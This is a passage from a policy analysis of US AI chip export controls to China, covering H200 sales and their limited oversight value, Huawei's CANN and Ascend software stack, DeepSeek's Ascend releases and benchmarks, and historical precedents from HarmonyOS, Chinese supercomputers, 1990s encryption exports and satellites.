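If the policy had worked and Chinese companies had bought a million H200s and planned to buy more, the US would have gained revenue and could have threatened to stop future sales. But it would have learned little about how the chips were used.

The threat would also work slowly. If chips last L years and a company's stock is spread evenly across all ages, then t years after sales stop

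share of chips still working = 1 − t ÷ L

With a life of five years, a company that owns 100,000 chips would still have 80,000 after one year and 40,000 after three. (It would also miss out on growth and on newer models, which in AI may hurt more than losing the old ones.)

American officials can't easily check who uses an H200 inside China, and Fleet Intelligence can't verify the identity of Hopper chips. Stronger monitoring could end the sales, given how Beijing reacted to suspected backdoors in the H20. Tang and Tran warn more generally that each extra layer of monitoring or conditions can make American companies lose their influence sooner.

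Nvidia has had trouble tracking its chips even where it sells freely. Huang used to say there was no evidence that anyone was diverting them to China, but at the Senate hearing he said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that lawmakers suspect of sending chips to China. Nobody has established that it did, and Huang testified that he had not believed it was doing so. Megaspeed had been paying Nvidia for its chips, but those payments did not establish where the chips went.

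Revenue can also give the buyer's government some power over the seller, whereas an overseer would want the buyer to depend on the seller. A company that earns a lot in China has a reason to lobby Washington for looser rules, and Beijing can approve or delay imports as part of a wider negotiation.

Renting comes closer to what an overseer needs, because the provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut it off. People with different views on selling chips tend to agree that renting is easier to oversee. Just Security, which opposes the sales, recommends renting out computing or exporting American models and applications instead. Moolenaar's letter would let Chinese customers rent chips from American cloud companies up to the same rolling threshold, if the companies checked customers' identities, logged each job, and kept out military users and anyone attempting a frontier training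 run. The November 2026 rule on remote access is more restrictive, but BIS decides applications case by case, so it could approve some with conditions like these.

Chip sales might undermine such an arrangement. Tang and Tran note that if H200s became widely available in China, demand for American cloud computing could fall, because owning chips can be cheaper and leaves a company less exposed to policy changes. The customers most likely to switch would be those most worried about an American cut-off, and the cloud provider would no longer be able to see their training runs.

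## How far has China's own AI software come, and did export controls cause it?

China's government could hold back H200 imports partly because its AI companies had an alternative. By December 2026, Huawei's Ascend chips and CANN software were running a DeepSeek model for the public on a large scale. Training has lagged behind. Chinese groups have trained several models entirely on Ascend, but DeepSeek reportedly won't train a flagship model mainly on Huawei's chips until 2027. Huawei began work on CANN before the US put the company on the Entity List in 2019, so the listing can't have started the effort. Export controls did much more to increase CANN's use than to start its development.

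### Huawei's stack, layer by layer

CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) plays the same role on Ascend chips as CUDA does on Nvidia's. It contains the compilers, the kernel libraries and the software that moves data between chips. According to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, CANN has to manage "Cube" cores, which multiply matrices, and separate "Vector" cores, which do most other arithmetic, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Each kind of core can run its own code.

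Much of CANN's job is to keep both kinds of core busy. Suppose a calculation has ten blocks, and each needs 4 microseconds on a Cube core and then 3 on a Vector core. Without overlap, the blocks take 10 × (4 + 3) = 70 microseconds. If the Cube core starts each block while the Vector core finishes the previous one, they take 10 × 4 + 3 = 43. CANN also has kernels that let chips exchange data while they compute. A developer who moves a kernel from CUDA has to plan this division of work again.

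Huawei needed several attempts to make its Ascend chips programmable by outsiders. 华尔街见闻's *华为AI芯片来时的路* summarises a 2026 book by the internet scholar Fang Xingdong, who interviewed Huawei staff. According to the summary, a Python tool from 2019 baffled programmers outside the company, and Huawei replaced it in 2022 with Ascend C, which anyone who knows C can follow. The Ascend 950 series then added a programming style much closer to CUDA's, where the developer writes code for one thread and the chip runs many copies. Zuhair, in *Huawei’s Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers*, attributes much of the interest in the 950PR to this change, which Huawei calls CANN Next, rather than to the chip's speed. The similarity makes CUDA code easier to rewrite for Ascend, though a kernel tuned for Nvidia's memory and threads would still need retuning.

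MindSpore, Huawei's counterpart to PyTorch, is a framework that sits above CANN. Engineers built a prototype in two months in late 2018, despite objections within Huawei that PyTorch and TensorFlow already existed. Eric Xu, then one of the company's rotating chairmen, replied that those frameworks were only five or six years ahead. The objectors had a point, because researchers mostly publish their code in PyTorch and MindSpore users have to translate it. MindSpore also gives Huawei only limited protection, since nobody can revoke PyTorch's licence.

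Huawei therefore also supports PyTorch, through an adapter called torch_npu. PyTorch's dispatcher has a spare hardware key, PrivateUse1, for accelerators that its main code doesn't cover. The adapter attaches Huawei's kernels to that key, so a matrix multiplication in an ordinary PyTorch program goes to Huawei's CANN instead of Nvidia's cuBLAS. But the adapter is outside PyTorch's main code. A Huawei engineer acknowledged at a 2024 meeting, described by McMahon, that PyTorch's developers don't automatically test their changes against such adapters, so an update can break one.

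ONNX, an open file format that Meta and Microsoft created in 2017, lets developers train a model on Nvidia GPUs and then run it on Ascend. They export the trained model as a file that lists its operations and learned numbers. Some PyTorch operations don't export cleanly, and developers have to rewrite them. ONNX doesn't help with training, so a lab that uses it this way still needs Nvidia chips to train each new model.

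### From complaints to launch-day support

Developers' accounts from 2024 and early 2025 were discouraging. McMahon quotes an intern who called working with the Ascend 910B "a road full of pitfalls" and could rarely find solutions to bugs online. Another developer complained that any public model needed deep optimisation by Huawei's engineers before it would run. Huawei sent teams to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to help them move code, much as Nvidia had once helped scientists. One commenter did not expect CANN to be mature and easy to use until 2027.

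On 5 August 2025, Xu announced that Huawei would make CANN open source. The decision fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with small networks favour compatibility. It also answered one of the complaints, because outside engineers who can read and change the code don't have to wait for Huawei to fix it.

Shan and colleagues found that only CUDA and CANN properly supported DeepSeek V4 on the day of its release in April 2026. AMD's software technically ran the model, but at one or two tokens (words or pieces of words) per second for each user, which is slower than people read. When DeepSeek released its previous generation of models, only CUDA worked on the first day.

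That comparison makes CANN look somewhat better than it is, because launch-day support depends on cooperation as well as good software. DeepSeek had designed V4 partly with Ascend in mind, so Huawei could prepare before the release. AMD's team did most of its work afterward and made the model over 100 times faster within 26 days. Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, also failed at first, but Nvidia's customers could use two open-source programs that worked on CUDA immediately. Huawei did not yet have a comparable community to rely on.

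### What DeepSeek released

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published the parts of its Ascend software that other developers would find hardest to write. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, lists them:

- a version of the kernel language TileLang that produces code for Ascend
- DeepGEMM, for multiplying matrices
- DeepEP, for communication between large numbers of chips
- FlashMLA, for the attention calculations that let a model handle long texts
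- TileKernels and DeepSelect, for vector arithmetic and for picking out the data a model needs

Each component has a counterpart that DeepSeek had already released for Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek said that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version, and that the components came close to the hardware's limits in several key tests. DeepSeek ran those tests itself, but other developers can repeat them.

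DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the framework it uses to serve its models, in two steps. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported the first release, on 20 October. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek added the Ascend code that it uses in production for its V4.1 Flash model on 1 December. The public version supports V4.1 Flash and offline inference, meaning jobs that run in batches, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. A company serving live users would probably have to add its own software.

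DeepSeek's performance on live traffic is good. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) reports that, for requests averaging about 98,000 tokens, answers start after a median wait of 277 milliseconds and then arrive at about 138 tokens per second. The wait is short partly because 97.2% of the input repeats earlier text that DeepSeek has already processed and stored.

### How Ascend compares with Nvidia's B200

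DeepSeek also published graphs of the same model running on Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's B200. The numbers below are approximate because a contributor to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 read them off the graphs for the article *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*.

| Requests each chip handles at once | Ascend 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend as a share of B200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
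| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

The Ascend chip is rated at about 18% of the B200's peak arithmetic speed and half its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory. It does better than 18% here because a chip generating answers spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, which leaves much of the B200's arithmetic capacity idle. With more requests at once, the B200 uses that capacity and pulls ahead.

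The row for 64 requests is probably closest to DeepSeek's real service, because each user would get 8,400 ÷ 64 ≈ 131 tokens per second, close to the 138 that DeepSeek reports. At that load, replacing 100 B200s would take about 213 Ascend chips.

*DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) reports a less favourable comparison. DeepSeek calculated that an Ascend chip earns 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour and a comparable Nvidia chip earns 318 yuan. Tokens from both chips sell at the same prices, so the difference in revenue reflects a difference in speed. By this measure, the Ascend chip is 37% as fast as the Nvidia chip. The sample covered two hours and a single model, and the calculation assumed the chips were busy 80% of the time.

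At w = 0.37, an Ascend chip does 37% of an Nvidia chip's work, so a buyer who could choose either would want the Ascend chip to cost at least 63% less, even if porting cost nothing. Electricity would raise the required discount, because the buyer would be running 2.7 times as many chips. A company that can't buy B200s only has to decide whether an Ascend chip is worth its price, and 118 yuan an hour is a useful starting point for that calculation.

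In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (October 2026), Shan and Patel forecast that DeepSeek would probably be using mainly Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027. They call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and describe a trade in which Huawei supplies chips to DeepSeek, which can't buy enough computing, and DeepSeek supplies the frontier models Huawei needs to prove its chips. *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*, in The Information, cites two people who say DeepSeek is also helping to design Huawei's future chips.

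The forecast seems reasonable for running models. But DeepSeek is an unusually favorable test case for CANN, because its engineers are known for programming chips at a very low level and Huawei gave them a lot of help. An ordinary company can now copy their work to run the same model, but it would have less help with a model of its own.

### Training models on Chinese chips

Training a model tests a software stack much harder than running a finished one does. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and small numerical errors can build up. Hardware faults also become routine. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 1,000 has a failure about every two days, and a cluster of 10,000 has one about every four and a half hours. The software has to recover each time without losing much work.

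In June 2026, Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen announced that they had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (Feng, 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*). Post-training refines a model that has already learned language from a huge body of text. The team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, which is a serious engineering result. However, someone else had already done the pre-training, which usually takes most of the computing.

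Several models have gone through all their training on Ascend chips:

- Pangu Ultra, a Huawei language model from 2025 with 135 billion parameters, trained on 8,192 Ascend chips
- Pangu Ultra MoE, also from Huawei in 2025, with 718 billion parameters, trained on about 6,000
- GLM-Image, an image generator that the Chinese lab Zhipu released in January 2026 and trained with MindSpore
- BitCPM-CANN, a small model for phones and other devices from the start-up ModelBest and Tsinghua University, which 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件* (2026) lists among its earlier stories

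Huawei's technical report on Pangu Ultra gives enough detail to estimate the computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the model learned from 13.2 trillion tokens:

6 × 135 × 10⁹ × 13.2 × 10¹² ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations

That is just above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, so by 2025 a Chinese company could do a training run large enough to concern regulators without using any Nvidia software.

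None of these models led the field, and the two largest came from Huawei, which had a strong reason to tolerate difficult tools. *Part 2*, an analysis of V4 in the newsletter AI Proem, argues that running the model on Huawei's chips did not show that CANN had matched CUDA or that Huawei could replace Nvidia in frontier training. DeepSeek's later releases weaken the first part of that argument but do not test the second. That test may come soon, since Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training its next flagship.

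A model trained on Huawei's Ascend chips was independent of Nvidia's software but not necessarily of foreign factories. Huawei designed the Ascend 910, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the original version. In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) still counted stockpiled processors and TSMC's production as part of Huawei's supply.

### Other Chinese stacks

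Huawei has several Chinese competitors, each with its own compilers and libraries. Cambricon adapted its chips to DeepSeek V4 at the model's launch, according to 每日经济新闻. Chu quotes an employee of Biren, another chip designer, who said that the company's unreleased BR20X performs at the level of Nvidia's H200 and that leading customers are testing it. Chu also reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported SenseNova Loop-9B, a model from the Chinese company SenseTime, from the day it came out. Judging by its name, Loop-9B probably has nine billion parameters, which would make it small by current standards.

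Support from ten chipmakers is good for SenseTime, but it also means that ten teams did much the same work. Dividing China's developers among ten platforms weakens the network effects of each one. Rival chipmakers could address both problems by adopting Huawei's CANN, but they have the same reason to avoid depending on Huawei that Huawei had to avoid depending on Nvidia.

Chipmakers may find it easier to agree on a shared language that sits above their own software. DeepSeek says it hopes the Ascend version of TileLang will serve as an example for other AI chips. If it does, the chipmakers could share kernels, though Huawei would keep an advantage from having DeepSeek's kernels first.

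### Limits on chip production

Even with better software, Huawei still has to make enough chips to run it. In 2025, the main obstacle appeared to be high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory chip maker, would produce two million stacks of this memory in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei has since developed its own memory for the Ascend 950, so the forecast no longer indicates how many chips it can make in total, but this kind of memory remains difficult to make.

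Each new chip is also much slower than Nvidia's. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950PR at 2,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, compared with 9,000 trillion for a B200. Huawei therefore needs to make several times as many chips as Nvidia to supply the same computing power.

Manufacturing problems also affect the software. Shan and Patel report that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sells the weaker ones as lower grades with fewer working cores or less memory. They ran copies of a small program that reads from memory on a 950PR with 56 Vector cores. Each read took 182 nanoseconds with 56 copies and 391 with 64, apparently because the last eight copies had to wait for a second round. A kernel that divides its work into 64 equal pieces would leave 48 of the 56 cores idle in that round, and the best division would differ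 on a grade with a different number of working cores.

Large buyers have claimed much of the supply of Ascend 950 chips. China AI Dispatch's newsletter *The Co-Design* cites a Reuters report that ByteDance had reserved half of production, with Alibaba and Tencent each taking hundreds of thousands of units. It adds that DeepSeek told customers to expect deeper price cuts once systems built on the chip shipped in volume. If those reports are right, many smaller Chinese companies will have to wait for Ascend chips even if they are happy with CANN.

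### What came first

McMahon dates CANN to at least 2019, the year Huawei was added to the US Entity List, which would leave open whether the listing prompted it. According to an account in 华尔街见闻, Huawei started CANN in 2018, a year after deciding to build an AI chip.

| Date | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 to 2017 | | The government sets up a national chip investment fund, launches the Made in China 2025 industrial plan and publishes a national AI plan |
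| June 2017 | | Huawei's leaders back a dedicated AI chip |
| April 2018 | Bars American companies from supplying ZTE | |
| August to December 2018 | | Huawei designs CANN, announces its full AI stack and builds a prototype of MindSpore |
| May 2019 | Puts Huawei on the Entity List | |
| August 2020 | Closes off foreign-made chips that depend on US technology | |
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China | Huawei introduces Ascend C during the year |
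| September 2024 | | Regulators reportedly discourage purchases of the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | DeepSeek's founder meets Huawei's engineers to plan for its next model |
| April to August 2025 | Blocks the H20, then allows it again | Huawei announces that it will open CANN |
| April 2026 | | DeepSeek V4 runs on CANN on launch day |

Industrial policy had been pushing Chinese companies towards their own chips for years before the US restricted AI chips. Huawei also had commercial reasons. In January 2016, its chip chief, He Tingbo, asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to license the company's mobile technology, and he refused. She concluded that Huawei could not get core technology by asking for it. This account comes from recollections that a sympathetic author published in 2026. The dates are harder to get wrong than the motives, since people who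 have lived through sanctions may remember being more far-sighted than they were.

### Did controls cause the effort, speed it up or supply its customers?

Neither the 2019 listing nor the 2022 chip rules could have caused Huawei to start CANN, because its engineers began designing it in August 2018. But fear of future controls could have shaped the project. The US had cut off ZTE four months before the design work began, and someone at Huawei very likely had that in mind.

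US pressure did directly lead Huawei to develop some parts of its system. Huawei started the core development of UnifiedBus, its technology for linking large numbers of chips, after the 2019 listing, when international standards bodies closed its membership. It also had to invent a new way to connect its Ascend 910s because it could no longer buy the American chips it had planned to use.

It is harder to tell whether controls sped the work up, because they gave Huawei more reason to do it while making it harder to do. An article in 凤凰网 describes the listing as the moment when Chinese technology companies understood how suddenly they could lose a supplier. According to 华尔街见闻, the remaining disagreements over strategy within Huawei disappeared after the rules of August 2020. But those rules also froze two of its best processor designs, and He spent nearly half her time in 2021 and 2022 coordinating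 Chinese suppliers to replace what Huawei had lost. Software probably gained more than chips did, since programmers don't need TSMC, but they do need chips to test on, so a shortage of Ascends would have slowed them too.

There is a stronger case that export controls mainly brought customers to Huawei's software. In early 2019, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best products, adapting models to Ascend was so hard that the head of the product team hardly dared to take on more customers. Huawei had a chip, a software platform (CANN) and a framework, but few people had a reason to use them. The 2022 controls gave many companies that reason, and their engineers then found bugs, wrote kernels and learned the tools. CANN began to benefit from network effects once Nvidia's products became scarce.

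DeepSeek is the clearest example. DoNews' *DeepSeek横空出世前夜，梁文锋密会华为昇腾* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Huawei's engineers in a Guangzhou hotel on 3 December 2024 to discuss running DeepSeek's next model on Ascend. Two years later, DeepSeek had written Ascend versions of its most important components. Huawei could not easily have hired a team as experienced in training frontier models, and DeepSeek would have had much less reason to do the work if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

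Beijing also pushed buyers toward domestic chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were informally discouraging purchases of the H20, and officials later tied some import approvals to purchases of domestic chips. CANN's growth since then is therefore a poor measure of the effect of US controls. DeepSeek met with Huawei about three months after the Bloomberg report, so pressure from Beijing may have helped start their partnership. DeepSeek also had patriotic and political reasons to work with Huawei. Its September announcement, quoted in 龙's *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, presents TileLang as a foundation for an independent and controllable software ecosystem.

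On present evidence, the controls probably affected how many people use CANN more than they affected Huawei's decision to build it. If the US had left Huawei alone, Huawei would still have built CANN, but it might have remained a minor platform, as MindSpore has among frameworks. Lifting the controls now would not reverse their effect, because DeepSeek has already published the kernels and China's government can keep restricting the alternative to CANN.

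### Evidence that would settle it

The three explanations predict different patterns in Huawei's records.

| If controls mainly... | Huawei's spending and staff on CANN should... | Use by other companies should... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| caused the effort | be close to zero until a control or a credible threat of one | start only afterwards |
| sped it up | already be growing, then grow faster than planned | grow as the software improves |
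| supplied customers | stay close to earlier plans | jump soon after each control, even before the software improves |

Huawei's internal budgets and hiring plans from 2017 to 2020 would be the best evidence, especially any plan it wrote before April 2018 and later revised. A plan from early 2018 for a full rival to CUDA would nearly rule out the first explanation. Huawei has little reason to release such documents, and the book relies on interviews instead.

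A comparison with companies that faced no embargo would help to separate the effect of controls from ordinary competition. Google and Amazon built chips and software of their own while they could buy as many Nvidia GPUs as they could afford, and Baidu and Alibaba announced AI chips in 2018 and 2019. Some of Huawei's progress would therefore probably have happened anyway. A simple estimate subtracts the growth of a comparable platform:

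effect of controls ≈ CANN's growth − growth of the comparable platform

In a hypothetical example, CANN gains 800 outside contributors after an export control, while a similar platform outside China gains 300. The estimated effect of the control would be the difference, 500 contributors. That estimate would be right only if both platforms would have gained the same number without the control, and no platform resembles CANN very closely. Public records of contributions to CANN also begin only in 2025, when it became open source, long after the most important controls.

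The H20's removal from the market in April 2025 offers a cleaner test, because access to Nvidia's chips changed suddenly. Beijing had been discouraging purchases of the H20 since 2024, but it didn't increase the pressure until late July. A jump in orders for Ascend chips and requests for help with CANN between April and July would favour the customer explanation. Later orders would be harder to interpret, because the US allowed the H20 again shortly before Beijing increased its pressure. Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance have the records that would show whether demand jumped.

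## What happened when access to earlier technologies was cut off?

The record on CANN is short, and Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia's chips make it hard to interpret. Earlier bans have longer records. With phone software, supercomputers, encryption and satellites, buyers could get a substitute with few or no American parts within about eight years of a US restriction, and sometimes at once. With jet engines, advanced lithography and Russian processors, the countries affected still had no competitive product many years later. The quick substitutes mostly grew out of published designs or came from suppliers in countries that the ban didn't target. The slow cases depended on manufacturing skills that can't be learned from published designs.

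### Google's services and HarmonyOS

The US put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, and Google stopped supplying its services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use the core of Android because it is open source, like PyTorch. But Huawei lost the Play Store, Gmail, Google Maps and the Google software that many apps rely on for notifications and payments, all of which are proprietary.

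Two months before the listing, Richard Yu, who ran Huawei's phone business, told a German newspaper that the company had prepared its own operating system in case it lost Android. Huawei launched HarmonyOS that August. The versions that reached phones from 2021 still contained open-source Android code and ran Android apps, so Chinese customers could switch without losing much. By August 2023 more than 700 million devices ran HarmonyOS, according to Fortune (2024), but the phones among them still depended on Android code.

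Huawei removed that code in HarmonyOS 5, which it released in October 2024, five years and five months after the listing. Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026) reports that versions 5, 6 and 7 passed that total 25 months later, counting phones, tablets and computers. Developers had to write new apps for them. They had produced over 100,000 by August 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei says HarmonyOS native apps top 100,000* (2026), while Google Play offers well over a million. (Huawei's larger figure of 460,000, from November, covers "applications and services" and presumably includes small services that run without installation.)

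HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, had 17% of China's smartphone market in the second quarter of 2025, according to Shen's *Huawei’s HarmonyOS maintains lead over Apple iOS in China*. It fell behind Apple's iOS at the end of that year, when the iPhone 17 sold well. Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone OS Market Share* puts it at 24% of Chinese sales and 5% of world sales in the second quarter of 2026. These figures imply that HarmonyOS has hardly any buyers abroad. If all its phones were sold in China, the Chinese market would be about 21% (5 ÷ 24) of the world market, which is close to China's actual share.

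Huawei's home market was unusually easy to win because Google's services had been unavailable in mainland China for years. Its Chinese customers therefore lost almost nothing in 2019. Customers abroad lost Google's app store, and Huawei's worldwide shipments fell from about 240 million phones in 2019 to about 35 million in 2021. The 2020 chip restrictions and the sale of Huawei's Honor brand probably caused more of that fall than the missing apps.

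The US can no longer threaten Huawei's phones by withholding Google's software. It lost little visibility, because Google had no app store in China to provide it.

### Intel's processors and Chinese supercomputers

In early 2015 the world's fastest supercomputer was Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had built with Intel processors. On 18 February the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) required a licence for any item under the bureau's jurisdiction going to NUDT or three national supercomputing centres. The stated reason was that the centres' machines were believed to be used for "nuclear explosive activities". BIS promised to review applications case by case, but eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reports that regulators turned Intel down.

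NUDT had planned to replace Tianhe-2's Xeon Phi accelerators with a newer Intel model, Knights Landing, and to pass 100 petaflops in 2016, according to TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year*. (A petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations per second.) After the refusal, it designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, instead. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, gives the chip's peak speed as 2.46 teraflops, or trillions of calculations per second. Knights Landing reached about 3 teraflops, so the Matrix-2000 had roughly 82% of the speed of the chip the US had withheld.

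The upgraded machine appeared on the TOP500, the public ranking of supercomputers, in June 2018. It was about two years late and slightly below the planned peak speed, and it still used Intel's Xeon as its main processor.

Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, judged that the embargo probably had no effect on the schedule of Sunway TaihuLight, the machine usually cited by people who think the ban backfired, because its builders had already planned to use the new ShenWei chips. ShenWei is a Chinese processor line, and insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) dates its first chip to 2006 at the latest. TaihuLight took first place in the TOP500 in June 2016 with 93 petaflops, nearly three times Tianhe-2's score.

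The ban led NUDT to turn to the Matrix-2000, because it could not buy the chips it wanted. China would have built TaihuLight anyway, so crediting the ban with both overstates its effect.

TaihuLight ran a version of Linux and had ordinary compilers for C, C++ and Fortran. Three of the scientific programs written for it became finalists for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing. The machine was much weaker on work that moves a lot of data. On HPCG, a benchmark for such work, it reached 0.3% of its peak speed, while Japan's Fugaku reached 2.8% a few years later.

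### China's absence from the TOP500

China had 228 of the 500 supercomputers on the TOP500 list in November 2019, according to China Daily's *China extends lead in quantity of Top500 supercomputers*. The count fell to 173 in 2022. Hsiao's *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* gives 134 for June 2023 and 62 for November 2024, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives 18 for November 2026. The list includes a supercomputer only if someone runs the benchmark and submits the result, and old machines drop off as the entry standard rises, so a country that submits nothing new gradually disappears from it.

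China's most powerful machines were the first to disappear from the global supercomputer ranking. In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named the supercomputer maker Sugon, an institute in Wuxi and NUDT as the leaders of China's work on exascale computers, which perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations per second. The bureau added seven more organisations to the Entity List in April 2021. A Chinese scientist then said that submissions to the ranking had "halted indefinitely" because of trade friction, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. The article also quotes a Global Times commentary warning that companies that ranked highly might face harsher sanctions.

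Sources disagree about when China stopped submitting supercomputers to the TOP500 list. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates this to 2017, Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* to about 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) to 2023. The dates may all be defensible, because less powerful Chinese systems kept appearing on the list for years after the flagships stopped.

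Outsiders lost a regular, comparable measurement of China's supercomputers. By 2023, Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, thought that China might be operating three exascale machines, but he knew their designs mainly from scientific papers about the research done on them (Ling, *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*). China's own national ranking also left them out. According to a 2024 Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Slashdot's *China Is Getting Secretive About Its Supercomputers*, the secrecy made it harder for the US government to judge China's capabilities. How much harder is unclear, because intelligence agencies have other sources.

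China came back in June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place with 2.198 exaflops, 22% more than the leading American system, El Capitan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) had put the centre that houses it on the Entity List five years earlier. According to Dongarra's (2026) *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, hardware development started in 2023. The processor uses the Armv9 architecture, which comes from the British company Arm, and nobody has disclosed which factory makes it or by what process. The November 2026 list included no other large new Chinese system, so outsiders can now measure one flagship but still have to guess about China's other large systems.

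LineShine's ranking also reveals little about AI. On a mixed-precision test, which resembles AI work more closely, it managed 7.9 exaflops to El Capitan's 16.7. Each of its processors performs at most 241 trillion 16-bit operations per second while drawing 690 watts. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, performs about 990 trillion on similar power. The whole machine has a 16-bit peak of about 11 exaflops:

11 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 11,000 H100s

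That is about 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using in December 2025. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that China was "hoping to convince the world export controls are useless". The controls did fail to keep a blacklisted centre from building a world-class scientific computer, but the machine isn't evidence that they failed to limit China's AI.

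### Encryption exports in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, US law classed strong encryption as a munition. For much of the decade, American companies could easily export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were at most 40 bits long. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. A machine that tries 90 billion keys a second, roughly the speed of one that the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998, needs

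- 12 seconds to try every 40-bit key
- about nine days to try every 56-bit key
- far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key

Foreign customers therefore got a version that a well-equipped intelligence agency could break.

Foreign buyers had alternatives to the weak encryption that US export rules allowed. The US had published a 56-bit standard, DES, in 1977, and Swiss researchers had designed a 128-bit cipher by the early 1990s. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in a survey 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong algorithms, and the researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average. Some foreign sellers advertised that export rules made American encryption weak.

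One of those foreign efforts was SSLeay, a free library for encrypting web traffic. The Australian programmers Eric Young and Tim Hudson began writing it in 1995, beyond the reach of the US rules. Its successor, OpenSSL, became standard on web servers worldwide, including in the United States, and ended up in American products.

The count of 805 needs some care because industry paid for the survey, which counted products rather than users. Most people abroad still browsed the web with Netscape's or Microsoft's software, which used weak encryption keys. Many of the foreign products might also have existed without any controls. When Bruce Schneier and colleagues repeated the survey in 2016, long after the US had relaxed its rules, 546 of the 865 products they found came from outside the country. The methods differed, so the totals aren't comparable, but a large foreign industry can clearly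 exist without a ban.

The most relevant part of this episode for AI is a bargain the US offered in 1996. Companies could export encryption of any strength after a single review if it included a way to recover the key, similar to the Clipper Chip's. This made access conditional on visibility, as a location check or an operating licence would. Few foreign customers had reason to accept, because they could buy strong encryption without key recovery from other suppliers.

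The US government gave way in stages and relaxed most of its controls on encryption exports in January 2000. Officials still reviewed products before sale, received reports after export and could require a licence for sales to foreign governments, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* notes that the count of foreign products "arguably" contributed to the change. The weakened export mode stayed in software long after the change, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using it.

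### Satellites without American parts

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after take-off. Engineers from two US satellite makers, Loral and Hughes, took part in reviews of the failure, and members of Congress concluded that the engineers' advice could help China build better missiles. In response, Congress used its defence bill for 1999 to put commercial communications satellites under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern weapons, from 15 March of that year.

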